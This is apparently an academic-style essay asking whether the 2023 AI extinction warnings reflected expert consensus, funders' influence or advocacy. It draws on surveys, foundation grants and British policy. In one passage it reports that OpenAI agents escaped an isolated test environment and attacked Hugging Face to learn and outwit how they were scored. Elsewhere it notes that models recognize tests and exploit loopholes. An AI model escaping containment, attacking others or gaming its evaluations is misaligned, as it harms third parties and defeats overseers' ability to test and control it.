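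Low response rates may also have skewed the results. A reader commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* argued that researchers who don't worry about AI may not have opened the survey, which would make the discipline look more worried than it is. The same reader acknowledged that Grace and colleagues had tried to reduce this bias and had found no sign of it when they compared answers to individual questions. The survey could also understate concern. As Portfolio notes, the 2024 sample probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences that AI Impacts drew on, and some of the most alarming estimates come from employees of those companies.

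The two rows of dates in the table are more damaging. If machines can do every task, they can presumably do every occupation, since occupations consist of tasks. Yet in both surveys the researchers expected machines to be able to do every occupation decades after they could do every task. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap. In another comparison, they found that respondents expected machines to do every task in 17 years when asked to name a year for a given probability, but in 34 years when asked to name a probability for a given year. If experts shared a method of forecasting AI, their answers would not depend so much on the form of the question. Grace and colleagues warn that expertise in AI does not make researchers experts in forecasting.

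The survey supports the Extinction statement much more than the Pause letter. In 2024, 72 percent of respondents wanted more research on AI safety, a view close to the statement's claim that the risk deserves priority. On the speed of development, 34 percent preferred a faster pace, 29 percent the current one and 34 percent a slower one. That last group included the 9 percent who wanted a much slower pace, up from 5 percent. FLI's demand was narrower than a general slowdown, so some respondents who did not want a much slower pace might still have accepted it, but the discipline had no common policy on the question FLI had raised.

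AI researchers also worried more about other risks than about extinction. In the 2024 survey, 83 percent were seriously concerned about AI spreading false information, compared with 46 percent about a powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which just 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern. People can rank a danger low among their daily worries and still want the government to prepare for it, as most do with pandemics. But a minister who assumed that the 2023 signatories spoke for AI researchers would have misjudged the field's priorities.

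### Specialists and forecasters

Specialists may not be the best people to ask about events that have never happened. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in a 2022 tournament with experts on various dangers and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting political and economic events. The median AI specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Among all the experts and superforecasters, estimates ranged from less than one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37 percent at the 95th, even without the seven people who answered zero.

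The participants discussed the question for months, and the two groups barely moved toward each other. Their failure to converge is stronger evidence against shared tests of validity than the gap itself, because people who agree on what counts as evidence should move closer when they exchange arguments. The superforecasters may be wrong, since skill at predicting elections a year ahead may not carry over to predicting a technology decades ahead. But governments still had two respectable sources of advice whose estimates differed almost eightfold.

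The institute has since built a standing panel of AI experts and checks its forecasts against events. For questions that no event will clearly settle, it sometimes asks panelists to predict one another's judgments. According to a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert expected 23 percent of the panel to say in 2030 that AI had followed a scenario of rapid progress. The institute had first reported this figure as the probability of the scenario, and corrected the description after a critic objected. This is a reasonable way to make a vague question answerable, but it measures expected opinion. A panel could predict its own opinion perfectly and still be wrong about AI.

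The same fact can also support opposite forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, some participants expected governments to restrict dangerous models early, and read Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as a sign that such models had arrived. Others expected late restrictions and argued that voluntary restraint by companies takes the place of government action.

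Experts agree more when the question is about less extreme harm. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if nothing changed. But an outcome counted as catastrophic if it either killed over a million people or cost over $100 billion, and a single bad hurricane can cost that much. With practical safeguards in place, the number of risks above 10 percent fell to five, including cyberattacks and weapons, unemployment and inequality, and the concentration of power. These experts share a belief that AI could do serious harm soon, which supports regulation but not specifically a warning of extinction.

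### How much the safety community agrees

People who work on existential risk for a living do not seem to agree much more closely than the respondents to the AI Impacts survey. In February 2026, the organizers of a small, invitation-only summit on existential risk surveyed the leaders and thinkers who were due to attend, and 59 of them let the organizers publish their answers. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent, and the mean was 34 percent. The question didn't mention AI, and at least one respondent was thinking mainly of nuclear war after a collapse of civilization, so the figures are not strictly comparable with those of AI Impacts.

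The estimates ranged from 5 to 95 percent, with the middle half between 14 and 50 percent, so the 59 did not agree closely. But none of them gave less than 5 percent, while about half of the wider discipline had given 5 percent or less in 2023. All 59 think the danger is large enough to work on, as would be expected of people who chose to work on it.

They also disagreed about causes. Some thought that researchers could solve the problem of giving AI systems the aims people intend, and had already fixed many of the problems seen as warning signs. Others thought that current models were badly flawed in this way and that the same flaws would be disastrous in more capable ones. Those who expected very capable AI soon leaned toward spending more on preventing AI from escaping control, and those who expected it later leaned toward spending less. They agreed more on policy. Of the 59, 43 wanted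 more work on preventing people from using AI to seize power, and outside oversight of companies' voluntary safety commitments had wide support.

By Haas's criteria this looks more like an interest group than an epistemic community, although the arms controllers Adler studied were also divided and still helped write a treaty. The leaders of 2026 broadly agree that competition could produce systems nobody can control, but they don't agree on how likely that is or what evidence would show it.

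How the organizers chose their guests also matters. One critic complained that the summit had invited people partly because they held similar views, asked them to read well-known colleagues' memos, and then presented the result as the opinion of the field. One of the organizers replied that many attendees would have thought about these questions beforehand, and that many had probably completed the survey before reading the memos. Another reader pointed out that someone who thinks very capable AI is far off has little reason to become a leader in AI safety. A public event at Harvard shows how much self-selection can matter. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that, before the event, the audience's mean answer to a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question was 50.5 percent. The audience was more pessimistic than the summit's leaders and almost certainly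 knew less about AI.

Even close agreement among researchers would have been weak evidence of shared knowledge. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 AI models from 33 developers to the AI Impacts question. The median answer was 10 percent, and nine tenths of the answers lay between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, a far narrower range than among human researchers. The models had presumably learned from much the same text, including reports of the AI Impacts surveys. People who read the same forums can also arrive at similar numbers without testing anything independently.

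### A real community or advocates with credentials?

On the more generous interpretation, the disagreement is to be expected because the specialists belong to a much larger discipline. Haas required agreement about the ozone layer only among chemists who had studied the problem, not among all chemists. A researcher who makes image recognition faster may know little about whether a very capable system would resist being switched off.

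Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) supports this view. Field wanted to explain why estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe range from 99 percent, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, to practically zero, for Yann LeCun, the former chief AI scientist at Meta. Earlier surveys had collected probabilities without checking whether respondents knew the arguments. Field checked and found that many machine learning experts had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. If so, the wider discipline's doubts carry less weight than the number of doubters would suggest.

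Yet this argument is weaker than it seems. Most doctors have never studied homeopathy, but that does not make homeopaths an epistemic community. Researchers may have skipped the literature on AI safety because what they had heard of it didn't convince them. LeCun certainly knows the arguments and rejects them. The atmospheric scientists were different because skeptics could measure the gases and the ozone for themselves.

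LeCun disputes the warnings partly because he considers centralized control of AI the biggest danger and thinks fears of an unstoppable AI takeover are overblown. He expects AI to "mediate all of our information diet". If he is right, rules that only a few giant companies can afford to follow would increase the danger. This causal disagreement concerns the effects of policy as well as the technology, and it leads LeCun to oppose some of the measures that FLI wanted.

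Other dissenters expect AI to be important in the way electricity was, with effects that spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are the best-known defenders of this view of AI as a "normal technology". They can dispute the warnings without showing that extinction is impossible, by saying that nobody can reliably estimate its probability and that a figure such as 5 or 10 percent makes a guess look like a measurement.

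Prominent people on the other side agree with them on this last point. In September 2026 Hinton told the BBC that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. It is hard to have shared tests of validity for an estimate that nobody knows how to make, though it is consistent to be alarmed by a danger one cannot measure.

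Researchers who study the harms of AI rarely settle such disputes because they rarely discuss them with one another. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 3,555 papers from AI safety and AI ethics, a neighboring field concerned mostly with injustice and other harms that are already happening. They had an AI model score how far each paper dealt with the other field, and placed 95.4 percent of the papers in a category they call disengagement. Only 32 papers attacked the other field. Most technical papers have no reason to discuss a neighboring field, so the 95.4 percent figure exaggerates the estrangement. The study also found common concerns, such as transparency and weak governance. Still, AI safety research mostly anticipates harm while AI ethics research mostly documents it, and researchers in the two fields have not agreed on how to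 weigh the two kinds of evidence.

The signatories of 2023 therefore look only partly like an epistemic community. Most had recognized expertise, and many shared a broad idea of how AI might escape control, which is more than most campaigners can claim. But they had no agreed way to find out whether they were wrong, and on this point the skeptical interpretation, that they were advocates with very good credentials, is more convincing.

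### What the International AI Safety Reports added

At the first AI safety summit, in November 2023, governments asked for a scientific assessment that might have filled the gap. Bengio has chaired both resulting reports. Ninety-six experts wrote the first, published in January 2025, and more than 100 contributed to the second, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). Over 30 countries and international organizations nominated people to an advisory panel. The second report's senior advisers included Hinton and Russell but also Narayanan, and Kapoor was one of its writers.

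Their participation is an achievement, since skeptics and worriers had to work from one summary of the evidence. The report sorts the dangers into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and effects on society as a whole, with gaps in the evidence marked. However, a contributor's name on it is weaker evidence of agreement than a signature on the Extinction statement. According to the disclaimer, the contents don't necessarily represent the views of anyone in the writing or advisory groups. The report also makes no policy recommendations, whereas the experts in Haas's model share a policy aim.

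In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025), who contributed to both reports, distinguishes between gathering evidence and forming a consensus. He considers the first report the best synthesis available for AI policy but knows of no established process for agreeing on what it means. He compares this with the UN's climate panel, whose authors meet repeatedly to argue out their differences. Where they can't agree, they express their uncertainty in standard terms tied to numerical ranges. Governments then go through the summary line by line, and the scientists can veto changes that misstate the science.

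Bommasani wants NeurIPS, the largest AI conference, to try something similar. He doubts that it would be easy on extreme risks, where AI experts disagree most. He also repeats a criticism of the climate panel, that experts seeking consensus may concentrate on likely outcomes and play down extreme ones. Experts' failure to agree about extinction is therefore weak evidence that it is unlikely.

The nearest thing to a shared test in AI is an evaluation, in which researchers check whether a model can do something dangerous. Skeptics can repeat these evaluations. But Bommasani notes that experts have not agreed on which ones are state of the art, although European law requires companies to use state-of-the-art evaluations. Experts also disagree about whether the amount of computation used to train a model, which FLI suggested in 2023 as a measure of its power, is a good guide to risk.

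Bengio and colleagues report that testing has become harder because models more often recognize tests and exploit loopholes in them, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. The second report comes closest to Haas's idea of an epistemic community in its treatment of cyberattacks, where security teams can examine real cases. On loss of control, it gives governments a common starting point for debate, but the tests that could settle the debate do not yet exist.

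### Did the incidents of 2026 change minds?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that some 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test scored them and to outwit it. Both sides finally had an event they could examine. Someone worried about extinction can see it as proof that systems pursue aims nobody gave them, while a skeptic can see badly secured software that did what its training rewarded and conclude that companies need better engineering.

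Several well-known researchers spoke out in the following weeks. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, said he now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, as Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) also reports estimates from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who said about 50 percent without giving a date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly said 70 percent within three years if there were no regulation or coordinated slowdown. One cannot average these estimates, because they cover different time periods and assume different conditions.

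They also come from a small circle. Irving was one of twelve current and former lab employees interviewed by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that warns about AI. Palisade admits that it found people through its own contacts and that safety teams are overrepresented. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave a figure of at least 10 percent, which he called absurdly high. Another interviewee, Mary Phuong, told viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab paid her salary.

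Two small surveys suggest that researchers disagree about the risk. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that nearly 40 percent wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. About 64 percent found it very or somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, but almost half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes a Svenska Dagbladet survey of 50 Nordic researchers and experts. Three of them, mathematics professors in Gothenburg, put the chance of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050 at 60 to 80 percent. Others thought the evidence for a catastrophe very weak, and a third group thought too little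 was known to estimate the chance.

None of this shows that the incidents changed expert opinion in general. AI Impacts published its latest survey in September 2026, but its respondents answered in December 2024, so the rise in the median from 5 to 10 percent cannot be a reaction to the Hugging Face incident. The Cybernews and Nordic samples have no earlier round to compare with. Some individuals have clearly become more worried, but they had more reason to speak to reporters that autumn than people whose views had not changed.

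A better survey would follow a random sample of researchers from the whole discipline over time, pay them enough that most would answer, and test how well they know the arguments. It would also split the extinction scenario into steps: whether companies will build systems more capable than people, whether those systems will pursue aims nobody intended, whether tests would reveal this in time, and whether people could still stop the systems. For each step, respondents would give a probability and name a result that would change their minds. They would take the survey again after some of those results had come in.

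The results would strongly support Haas's model if people who knew the arguments, including those outside AI safety, gave similar answers about the steps, named the same tests and revised their views in the same direction. They could still differ about the final probability. If safety researchers agreed on policy but not on causes, and kept their estimates whatever the tests showed, they would fit Keck and Sikkink's description better. Two well-informed groups that relied on different tests and whose views did not converge would look like rival epistemic communities, and governments could choose between them. For any of these results to apply to 2023, the survey would have to include signatories of the two statements and compare their answers with what they had published before the statements appeared.

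## What the funders' money explains

AI researchers disagreed too much about the risk of extinction from AI for expert agreement to fully explain why leaders took up the warnings of 2023. Money might explain more. Rich donors had spent years paying for the AI risk field's staff, conferences and research, and by the autumn of 2023 one foundation was also paying the salaries of people who worked in congressional offices.

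### Who paid for what

That foundation was Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The foundation was also CAIS's largest recorded funder, while FLI depended on a few very rich individuals.

| Date | Funder | Recipient | Amount | Purpose or status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Elon Musk | FLI | $10 million | For research grants; the sum he actually paid is unclear |
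| 2021 | Vitalik Buterin | FLI | Most of the $670 million FLI recorded that year | Unconditional gift of cryptocurrency, worth about $500 million when sold |
| November 2022 | Open Philanthropy | CAIS | $5.2 million | General support |
| February 2023 | Open Philanthropy | CAIS | $1.4 million | Philosophy fellowship, a workshop and research prizes |
| April 2023 | Open Philanthropy | CAIS | $4.0 million | General support |
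| October 2023 | Open Philanthropy | CAIS | $1.9 million | General support for about one more year |

About 85 percent of Open Philanthropy's money for CAIS preceded the Extinction statement. Open Philanthropy's November 2022 notice described CAIS's work as technical research and field-building. The April 2023 notice on the website of Good Ventures, Moskovitz's foundation, added advocacy. The funder evidently knew that CAIS was moving into public campaigning, though a general-support grant is not earmarked for any particular statement.

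Open Philanthropy called the October 2023 grant an "exit grant". It gave no reason for leaving in its notice, but the timing is odd if the foundation was mainly paying for headlines, since CAIS had just had its greatest success. In a later review of its own work, Open Philanthropy wrote that its early commitment to AI safety had contributed to greater awareness of the risks, and gave CAIS's headlines as an example.

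It is less clear when the money reached CAIS. Cause IQ shows that CAIS took in $6.7 million in 2022 and spent $0.8 million. But Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, an entry in another database of tax filings, lists the November 2022 grant under 2023. If that is when CAIS received it, some other donor supplied most of its first-year revenue. Either way, CAIS entered 2023 with several million dollars unspent.

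Musk's gift to FLI is harder to trace. Campos and Schiff put it at $10 million, but the tax filings on ProPublica show only $2.1 million in contributions to FLI in 2015 and $10.6 million from all donors between 2014 and 2018. Musk may have paid in instalments, paid some of the researchers directly, or given less than he announced.

Buterin's gift was far larger, but FLI had very little of it left when it published the Pause letter. He had given tokens of the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu and expected FLI to get between $10 million and $25 million for them, according to MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI* (2026), but FLI got about $500 million. In 2022, FLI gave $372.7 million to other charities and lost $150.8 million on its investments, which left it with $11.6 million at the start of 2023.

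The Future of Life Institute (FLI) probably still had access to some of the money. Its sister organization, the Future of Life Foundation, received $25 million in 2022, according to Cause IQ. Another related body, the Lightcone Foundation, has FLI's executive director on its board. It gave FLI $45.2 million in 2025, over 99 percent of FLI's revenue that year, according to FLI's *Financial Statements*. FLI says on its website that it covered most of its 2025 spending from funds that work as an endowment. If FLI had the same backing in 2023, that would explain how it could spend $16.3 million while taking in $4.9 million, and end the year with only $1.2 million in its own accounts.

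Jaan Tallinn's influence on the Future of Life Institute (FLI) is easier to establish than the size of his gifts. FLI wrote in an earlier version of its finances page that donors did not influence its positions, "with the exception of Jaan Tallinn". It now says that he helps make decisions as a director and that its conflict-of-interest rules apply to him as they do to the rest of the board. He would have the same vote if he had never given FLI anything, so his board seat explains his influence better than his donations do.

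The grants aimed most directly at government funded AI fellowships rather than FLI or CAIS. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. American law allows nonprofits to pay the salaries of temporary government staff. The Horizon Institute, which arranges such placements, put nine fellows in the offices of Republican members of Congress and six with Democrats, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. It placed others in the Department of Defense.

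A critic quoted in the same article called this a conflict of interest, because it let the AI industry put its own staff where Congress writes the laws. The Horizon Institute replied that the program does not pursue particular policy goals or screen applicants for their views. Fellows worked in both parties' offices, which supports this reply a little, but they could all have held the same opinions about AI. RAND, a think tank that advises the government, also received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy, according to a press report excerpted by The Living Library.

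These grants were part of a much larger program. Campos and Schiff write that Open Philanthropy started funding work on AI risk in earnest in 2016 and had given $330 million by 2023. The money paid for training young researchers and for conferences, and it kept older groups such as Yudkowsky's institute going. In 2023 FLI and CAIS could therefore draw on a field that donors had been building for years. Open Philanthropy quickly increased its grants for AI policy after the two statements drew attention.

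### Where each model puts a funder

Under Haas's definition, people belong to an epistemic community because of their expertise, so funding one does not make someone a member. Moskovitz made his fortune in software companies, which does not make him an authority on whether an AI system would resist being switched off. His money could still matter indirectly. Cross expects cohesive communities to have more influence, and donors paid for much of the training and many of the meetings that made this one cohesive.

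Donors also chose whom to pay. In Adler's study, the American government picked one group of arms control thinkers over its rivals. With AI, a foundation had already chosen which researchers to fund before most ministers asked for advice. This weakens Haas's explanation if the foundation preferred researchers who shared its fears. It had no easy way to tell whether those researchers were right. Campos and Schiff point out that a funder of environmental work can measure water quality, but extinction happens at most once. Funders of work on AI risk had to rely on indirect signs of progress, and their choice of signs depended on what they already believed about where AI was heading.

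The industry scientists in Haas's ozone case stood by findings that hurt their employers. A researcher who warns of extinction while funded by someone who already fears it faces no such conflict. The warning may still be correct, but the researcher's persistence is weaker evidence that it is.

Funders fit much more easily into Keck and Sikkink's model. Foundations can be members of an advocacy network, and money is one of the services members exchange. However, the model treats a foundation as one member among many, while a foundation that supplies most of a group's budget can affect what the group is willing to say. Keck and Sikkink also wanted to explain how groups with little money influenced powerful governments. CAIS was still such a group in 2023, by Washington's standards, but FLI was not after Buterin's gift.

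The original definition of a functional actor fits funders better than it fits FLI or CAIS, because a donor can affect security decisions without being under threat or calling for anyone's protection. Floyd, however, would exclude most donors because they do not speak up.

Musk, the vocal funder, signed the Pause letter, which made him a requester in Floyd's scheme. He would have had the same role even if he had not given money to FLI eight years earlier.

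In 2023 CAIS received about $1.5 million from a publicly unnamed donor through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, according to Grantable. The foundation mostly passes on money for donors, who can remain anonymous. The gift could have covered nearly two years of work at CAIS's 2022 rate of spending. If it affected a security decision, the donor would be a functional actor by the 1998 definition. For Floyd, the donor is only a factor in what CAIS was able to do.

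Floyd's rule is reasonable in a theory about what people say, since a donor who says nothing has not supported any particular policy. But an explanation of the events of 2023 that uses this rule will overlook donors who could have closed an organization by not renewing a grant. Researchers would need to examine the funding separately, and none of the three models includes a method for this.

### Did the warnings serve the AI companies?

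Some critics argue that the warnings succeeded because they were good for business. In one version of this argument, talk of extinction drew attention away from the harm that AI products were already doing. In another, it encouraged rules that large companies could afford to follow and their smaller competitors could not.

Kayser-Bril (2026) argues for the first version in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. He works for AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies the effects of automated decisions. Tobacco companies in the 1950s responded to evidence against cigarettes by asking for more research. He argues that AI companies improved on this method by talking about future dangers so large that discrimination and deepfakes looked minor beside them. This also let the companies claim that only the makers of such powerful systems could control them.

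Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. Official documents from the United States in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021 did not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI. By September 2023 von der Leyen was repeating the extinction warning to the European Parliament, and moments later praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had helped design in the United States. He adds that she later pushed to weaken much of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI.

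But ChatGPT also came out between those documents and the speech, and could explain the same change. Kayser-Bril does not claim to have found a plan, and thinks it more likely that executives saw the power of the story and used it. His explanation depends on the companies having started the campaign. He attributes the Extinction statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who signed it, but CAIS wrote and published it.

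The AI Act passed in 2024 with rules on the use of AI in hiring, lending and policing. If talk of extinction had crowded out present harms, we would expect legislators to have dropped such rules. The Act might have been stricter without the warnings, but showing this would require evidence that negotiators gave up particular rules because they were worried about extinction.

What advocates asked for gives some support to the second version of the argument. *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a press account of the debate in Washington, lists licenses for AI companies and restrictions on open-source models among the policies that effective altruists and their allies were promoting. Google could easily afford a license, but the expense might put a start-up out of business. Restrictions on open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt, would also protect companies that sell access to closed ones.

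The funders' investments are the best evidence for either version. Moskovitz and Tallinn were both early investors in Anthropic, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. Campos and Schiff trace such ties back to Peter Thiel, once the main donor to Yudkowsky's institute, who became DeepMind's first investor after Yudkowsky introduced him to its founders. TNW reports that the amount Coefficient Giving projects it will spend on AI safety depends on Anthropic and OpenAI going public. The people who pay for warnings about these companies therefore stand to gain financially if the companies do well.

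But the Pause letter makes little sense as a favor to the leading companies. FLI asked them to stop their most important work for six months, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign. A halt might have helped a competitor catch up. Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, the same year, so he may have had a selfish motive, but FLI did not share it. FLI refuses donations from large technology companies and from anyone trying to build AI as capable as people, and it names Anthropic and xAI among those it would turn down.

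Companies also fought rules that CAIS wanted. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill that CAIS's lobbying arm co-sponsored. Transformer's *AI embraces crypto's dirty politics* reports that OpenAI later hired lobbyists to resist new regulation in the state. The companies also didn't need two nonprofits to be heard in Washington. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Google's parent company each spent over $10 million in 2023 on lobbying about AI and many other subjects, while CAIS's lobbying arm spent $80,000, according to OpenSecrets figures in an article that the forum user Espiritdescali reposted.

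This does not fully rule out the industry-interest explanation. A company can welcome a vague warning and oppose a specific law, and OpenAI's record fits that pattern, since Altman signed the Extinction statement and his company opposed the bill. A warning that advocates meant sincerely could still have been useful to the executives who signed it.

People close to the industry have made nearly the opposite accusation. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, complained that "propaganda money" from effective altruists was turning the public against AI. Political groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump say that the safety movement promotes rules that would favor Anthropic. This charge fits the funders' investments better than the claim that they serve the industry as a whole, because a safety rule could hurt Meta and help Anthropic, which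 is known for caution. But it is only an argument about motive. Tallinn had money in Anthropic and a seat on FLI's board, yet FLI asked Anthropic to pause along with everyone else.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now criticizes the company, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many advocates may be "too cozy with AI companies" and too reluctant to propose measures that would really hurt them. He said they do not raise the alarm to help the labs. If he is right, the warnings are sincere, but money and friendships affect which remedies advocates leave out.

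The two statements of 2023 seem to fit this pattern. FLI, whose largest donor had made his money in cryptocurrency, asked the labs to stop, while CAIS, whose main funder had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, asked them for nothing. But these are only two cases, and CAIS had a simpler reason to leave out demands, since more people would sign without them. Its support for SB 1047 a year later also suggests it was willing to annoy the companies.

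### How to tell whether money made the difference

The grants paid for salaries and offices, but it is harder to know what would have happened without them. According to Campos and Schiff, effective altruists define a grant's real effect as the difference between what happened and what would have happened if the money had gone elsewhere. Defenders of Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI argue, for example, that OpenAI would have raised the money from somebody else. By the same reasoning, another donor might have paid for CAIS, or Hinton and Bengio might have published a warning without CAIS.

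FLI's own history allows a rough comparison between its funding and its influence. Between 2015 and 2017 it received only two or three million dollars a year, yet it organized open letters and principles that thousands of researchers signed. In 2021 and 2022 it had hundreds of millions of dollars but no success comparable to the Pause letter. That letter reached a worldwide audience a few months after ChatGPT came out, when FLI held less than 2 percent of what Buterin had given it. FLI could organize an open letter on a small budget, but even hundreds of millions of dollars could not make leaders pay attention before they had a reason to.

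This comparison underestimates slower effects. FLI used the new money to hire policy staff and fund other groups, which may have helped it follow up on the letter once officials started asking questions. Fellows in congressional offices would also have had little to do on AI risk until their employers took an interest. Money spent years earlier could therefore have made a difference in 2023 without visible results before then.

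A better test would compare groups that all wanted political influence and had similar funding but different results. Buterin's other famous gift of 2021 doesn't allow that comparison. He gave cryptocurrency worth an estimated $1.2 billion to a fund for COVID-19 relief in India, according to *Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India’s COVID-19 crisis?* (McGregor, Lau and Mukherji, 2021). A relief fund is supposed to pay for medical help, so its failure to change how governments think about pandemics would not show whether money brings political influence.

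Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a closer comparison to CAIS. Open Philanthropy, Buterin and Tallinn have each given it at least $500,000, according to MIRI's *Transparency and Financials*. MIRI had warned of the same danger long before CAIS existed, but von der Leyen repeated CAIS's sentence and not Yudkowsky's demand to shut down advanced AI research. Since these groups shared several funders, CAIS's mild wording and famous signatories probably explain the difference better than funding does. Confirming this would require checking how much each group could spend on publicity in 2023.

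Researchers could do this systematically with the public list of grants from Open Philanthropy, which also funds work on farm animals, pandemics and other subjects. They could pick groups that received between $2 million and $10 million in 2022 and 2023 to influence policy, and record how far each had got on the five-step scale a year later. If the AI groups reached wording and access far more often than equally funded groups in other fields, something besides money must explain the difference, such as ChatGPT or the standing of the signatories. Money would look more important if richer groups did better within every field, and if AI groups with eminent supporters but no large donors had got nowhere.

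The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 was close to a natural experiment. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI* reports that FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 organizations connected with AI, many of them concerned with safety. Its bankruptcy had nothing to do with the quality of their work, and it came in the same month that OpenAI released ChatGPT. Some groups had already received their money, while others were still waiting. If the groups that were never paid had as much influence in 2023 as those that were, funding probably mattered less than its critics believe. The comparison would need care, because other donors may have rescued the most promising groups, and FTX's creditors could demand some of the money back. Researchers would have to use what each group could spend in the spring of 2023 rather than what FTX had promised.

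## How the warnings reached governments in 2023

Haas, Keck and Sikkink, and the Copenhagen School would each expect officials to have behaved differently in 2023.

| Model | What officials should have done | What would count against the model |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic communities | Admitted that they were unsure what AI meant for their country's interests, asked experts, and adopted the experts' account of what causes the danger | They chose a policy before asking, or cited the experts' names but not their reasoning |
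| Transnational advocacy networks | Given way to pressure, taken up the campaigners' framing, and made commitments that campaigners then quoted back at them | They acted eagerly, with nobody pushing them |
| Securitization | Declared a threat to survival, won an audience's acceptance, and gone beyond the ordinary rules | They responded with ordinary laws, budgets and voluntary agreements |

A prime minister who quotes the Extinction statement may be learning from experts, giving in to a campaign or declaring a threat. The government's earlier plans, the prime minister's stated reason and the government's later actions help show which, since the quotation alone doesn't.

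### The United Kingdom

The British government started planning for AI before either warning was public. In mid-March 2023 it announced a task force on foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, and on 24 April it gave the task force £100 million. The press release on the funding, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, is mostly about economic growth. Ministers wanted companies and public services to use the new models widely, and expected pilots in public services within six months. They mentioned safety often, but largely as a way to give people enough confidence to use AI.

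On 24 May Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei at Downing Street. According to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), a joint statement issued that day, they discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". CAIS published the Extinction statement six days later, so its publication cannot explain Downing Street's use of that phrase.

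TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports, citing two people with knowledge of the same meeting, that Sunak asked his guests why they had signed a declaration that AI was as risky as pandemics or nuclear war. This is puzzling because the declaration had not yet been published. Sunak may have already known about the signatures, since CAIS collected names in advance, in which case CAIS had a prime minister's attention before it published the declaration. But the two people may also have confused the meeting with a later conversation after a year and a half, and then the meeting is evidence only of what the companies told Sunak.

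After the statement was published, Sunak shared it on Twitter and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this" (STV News, *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*). A day later, *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI* (Hayward, 2023) described the government as still keen on light regulation.

The Taskforce's purpose changed. On 18 June the government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as its chair. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* named safety research before a global summit in the autumn as a key focus for the coming months, and no longer mentioned pilots in public services. Hogarth belonged to neither FLI nor CAIS, but in April he had published an essay in the Financial Times calling for a slower race toward what he called "God-like AI". Sunak chose somebody whose worries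 were already public, much as the American government had in Adler's study of arms control.

Hogarth's account of his first eleven weeks almost illustrates Haas's model. According to the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), dated 7 September, the responsible department had about 1,500 civil servants but only one researcher on the most advanced AI when he arrived. By the time of the report, he had hired researchers with experience at DeepMind, Microsoft, CAIS and other organizations. The advisory board included Bengio and Christiano, alongside the deputy national security adviser and the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

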